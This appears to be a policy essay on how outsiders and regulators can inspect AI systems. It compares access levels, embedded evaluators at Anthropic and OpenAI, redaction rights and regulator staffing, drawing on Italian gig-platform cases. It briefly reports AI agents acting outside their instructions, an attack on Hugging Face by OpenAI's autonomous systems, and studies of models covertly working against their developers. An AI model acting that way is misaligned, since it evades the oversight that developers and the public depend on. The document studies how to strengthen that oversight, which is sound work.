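
| Access | What the inspector gets | Use in the appeals case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Repeat an appeal, or change one detail |
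| Gray-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | See how close a decision was |
| White-box | All parameters, the architecture and the calculations inside the model | Search efficiently for wording that reverses a decision, or retrain a copy to reveal hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Read the instructions and logs, and find out which faults the company already knew about |

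White-box access speeds up the search for failures because the inspector can calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output. With only black-box access, the inspector has to guess which changes to try and test each one.

For the appeals agent, outside-the-box access would probably be more useful than white-box access. The courier lost because of an overloaded database, and studying the model's parameters would not have revealed that. In the gig cases, too, the best evidence came from records and internal documents. White-box access matters more when inspectors need to know what a model could do if someone else controlled it, such as whether it could give useful help with a cyberattack after being retrained to stop refusing.

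Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that an evaluator who tests only an agent's model may miss the effect of the software around it. Better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She also says that repeating someone else's test may require the model's weights (its parameters).

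According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers still decided in January 2026 how much access outsiders got, and often allowed only black-box tests. Auditors also had trouble verifying when a company had changed a model, for instance by storing its parameters less precisely to save computing power. The Glovo researchers had a similar problem with an app that changed about once a week, but they could read its version number.

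### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading developers let outsiders work inside their companies. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gives the main arguments for this. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But a company may use a model internally long before that, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wanted to become an embedded evaluator and soon did. But the gig cases also support it. Foodinho's message to Sebastian Galassi's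 account came from a procedure, and no test of the scoring formula would have revealed it.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. The company also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have.

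METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier, shorter exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations with narrower tasks. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for three of them, and Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

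| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward | METR sets the priorities within that run |
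| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, a handful of models |

OpenAI says the assessors can access source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on the task. This is much more than black-box access but less than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work.

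Access to staff is a particular weakness. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the Galassi case, the manager used Slack to give the instruction to disable the account. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

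### Who decides what the public reads

METR published a first assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

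Few outsiders could have produced this estimate, and readers cannot check most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing.

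Those redaction rights were broader than the ones Anthropic announced in October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The assessment began two months before the announcement, so it may have run under older terms. Even under the newer terms, Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of the categories.

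Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from employees during its work at OpenAI unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This could exclude important evidence. A court in Bologna learned from Deliveroo's own witness that staff corrected riders' statistics after accidents but not after strikes. An evaluator who heard something similar in casual conversation at OpenAI would need the company's confirmation or a document to publish it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can at least disclose the refusal.

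*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security hole, because publishing it early would help attackers. The delay does little harm as long as the final report describes the system as the evaluators found it. The Garante, for example, still recorded Foodinho's location leak to Braze, even though the company corrected it within four weeks of an inspection.

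The next table compares Transluce's published terms with the Garante's second inspection of Foodinho.

| | Transluce at OpenAI | The Garante at Foodinho |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | An agreement | The GDPR and Italian law |
| Time inside the company | Six weeks | Six days over about seven months |
| Choice of staff | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | The authority |
| Requests for more access | OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports any refusal | The company must comply or risk a fine |
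| False answers | The published terms mention no penalty | A criminal offence |
| Publication | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | The authority decides |
| Power to change the system | None | Orders, bans and fines |

Transluce will have far more time than the Garante had and probably more technical skill, but far less authority. Despite the Garante's authority, Foodinho refused to answer a question about staff access across borders, but it could not end the inspection by withdrawing its consent.

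Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on agreements because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, too few staff, and employees with close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR discloses. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with resident bank examiners, who have desks inside large banks. Both arrangements place inspectors inside the company, but a bank examiner works for a regulator, so the bank can't revoke the examiner's authority.

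Some of these objections have answers. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, which embarrassed the company and is some sign of METR's independence. The lack of legal authority is harder to answer. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

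Giving a regulator the full text would be a modest improvement. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no public authority is listed as a recipient. Officials bound by professional secrecy could read the evidence without passing it to competitors. The EU's Court of Justice already requires something similar for disputed trade secrets.

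### Who could inspect a model today

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but the number who could test a model themselves was well below that, because the staff included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technologists, and testing models is only part of the office's work. One unit deals with AI safety and another with regulation and compliance, and the office also promotes AI research and industry.

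Britain's AI Security Institute is better equipped for testing. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and it publishes Inspect, a free tool for testing language models. But it is a research body rather than a regulator, so it can't force companies to give it access to their systems.

National authorities start with less capacity. In 2021 Italian law raised the limit on the Garante's permanent staff to 200, for work ranging from hospital records to telephone marketing. The AI Act requires each country to give its authorities enough money and enough staff who thoroughly understand AI, data and fundamental rights, and to report on this to the Commission every two years. It also lets countries ask an EU panel of scientific experts for help, though they may have to pay a fee. Public staff figures rarely separate people who can run a controlled test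 from those who draft the decision, so it is hard to tell which countries are ready.

METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, which gives a rough idea of the staffing an inspection needs. At that rate, ten specialists who each work 44 weeks a year could complete about 16 inspections annually. Inspecting a company that resists would take more time than inspecting Anthropic did, and inspecting a simple system like the appeals agent would probably take less.

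Computing power is a further expense, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats it as a separate requirement of an audit. The expense would be minor for the appeals agent. If one run costs five cents, 30,000 tests cost €1,500, far less than the salaries of the people who check the answers. But just running a leading model for white-box work takes specialised hardware that few authorities own.

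The same few organisations also supply much of the expertise. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and is partnering with the AI Security Institute, while also working inside Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement. An authority that relies on METR to judge one of these companies would have to consider whether the risk of losing access to that company could affect METR's judgment. The authority could avoid this problem by hiring its own specialists, but AI companies pay much more than governments.

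### What an authority needs

The gig cases suggest which capacities would matter most. Each row of the table starts from something that went well or badly in an earlier case.

| Capacity | Success or failure in the gig cases | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Secure evidence at the start | Foodinho deleted years of data before riders could use it in court. | Order the platform and its supplier to keep the model version, prompts and logs. |
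| Export and analyse records | One file of reasons for closing accounts disproved what Foodinho had said. | Search tool calls and decisions across all cases, not a selection. |
| Test a product without notice | Researchers caught the Glovo app sending locations from an idle phone. | Open ordinary accounts and run tests from them. |
| Repeat a decision with one change | No authority reconstructed the assignment of a single order. | Run a copy of the whole agent, including its connected software. |
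| Measure human review | Neither Amsterdam court knew how often Uber's staff rejected a fraud signal. | Record every override, and have experts judge a sample without seeing the agent's answer. |
| Do statistics | Averages in Foodinho's expert report hid approvals too fast for a human. | Choose sample sizes, and look at peaks and groups as well as averages. |
| Reach the company that controls the system | Staff in Milan could not change software run from Barcelona. | Obtain documents and tests from the supplier of the model. |
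| Examine secrets safely | Uber kept its fraud limit from a driver, and nobody tested it. | Provide vetted staff, a secure room and rules on what they may publish. |
| Hear from workers and staff | A union official described riders who were afraid to strike. | Protect whistleblowers, and question employees without a manager present. |
| Return after the decision | The Garante found most of Glovo's faults again three years later. | Save the tests and repeat them on each new version. |

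Several of these capacities don't require any knowledge of machine learning. Labour inspectorates and financial police already have the skills to order a company to keep its logs, to export a database table and to question an employee privately. If an authority can hire only two or three technical specialists, it should probably use them to repeat decisions and to test products without notice, because inspectors in the gig cases did these two things least.

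The authority would also have to work faster than the Garante did, because an AI company may replace its main model several times in two years. The authority could answer one narrow question early, as the Milan prosecutors did with Glovo's hours, and leave the other allegations for later.

Inspectors need to be able to hear from workers, which is easy to neglect because it isn't technical. Couriers whose appeals the agent had rejected might notice that it always refuses people who write in Urdu, or that it answers within seconds at night. An inspector could then check these suspicions against the logs. Without such tips, the inspector would have to guess which of thousands of possible differences to look for.

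### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent that decides appeals closely resembles the gig cases, but many people who want AI inspections worry about much larger dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or an agent that escapes its developer's control. The comparison with Glovo is weaker for these dangers in several ways.

The gig inspectors studied harm that had already happened, often thousands of times, so they could count closed accounts and unrecognised hours. Inspectors of a more capable AI system cannot wait for a catastrophe and then measure how often it occurs. Testing in advance offers little help with very rare failures, because under the rule of three, showing that a failure occurs less than once in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure.

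Inspectors in other fields deal with this by examining precautions and near misses. Aviation authorities check maintenance records and investigate planes that nearly collided. AI agents have near misses too. Сизов writes that from late August to mid-October 2026, a new case of agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two. An inspector could check whether the company noticed each incident itself, how long that took and what the company changed. This is like establishing that Glovo's menu had no entry for a courier's death. Such checks can show that a company's precautions are poor, but good precautions don't prove that the risk is small.

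Another difference is that workers and their families often started the gig cases. A rider who lost an account after a strike prompted the research on Glovo's app, and French drivers' complaints led to Uber's fines in the Netherlands. If a model misbehaves inside a laboratory, there may be no injured person to complain, and people outside the company may never hear of it.

This objection doesn't apply to every case. The Garante opened its first investigations of Glovo and Deliveroo on its own initiative, and the attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI. Where there is no outside victim, the company's employees are the people most likely to notice a problem. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx told NPR. OpenAI's restrictions on conversations with staff are therefore more serious than they would be at a delivery company, where an inspector who gets nothing from the office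 can talk to couriers outside a restaurant.

Inspecting a leading AI model raises a security problem that the Garante never had. Its inspectors copied a file of account closures and took it away, and a theft of that file would have harmed couriers' privacy. Developers have good reason not to give an authority a copy of a leading model's weights, because anyone who stole them from the authority's server could remove the model's safeguards and run it anywhere.

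An inspector rarely needs a copy of the model's weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards for white-box audits, including ways to examine a model's internals without taking the weights away. OpenAI's assessors work on OpenAI's premises, using devices it provides. But under such arrangements the company controls the room, the computers and the model that the inspector sees, so it could present a version that behaves better than the one customers use.

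Inspectors can partly check whether a company is running the model they tested by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one of the model's parameters does. Inspectors would compare the hash of the model they tested with the hash of the model on the servers that handle real requests, ideally on a date the company didn't choose. They would need to check the standing instructions and connected software the same way, because changing either can alter the agent's decisions even when the parameters stay the same.
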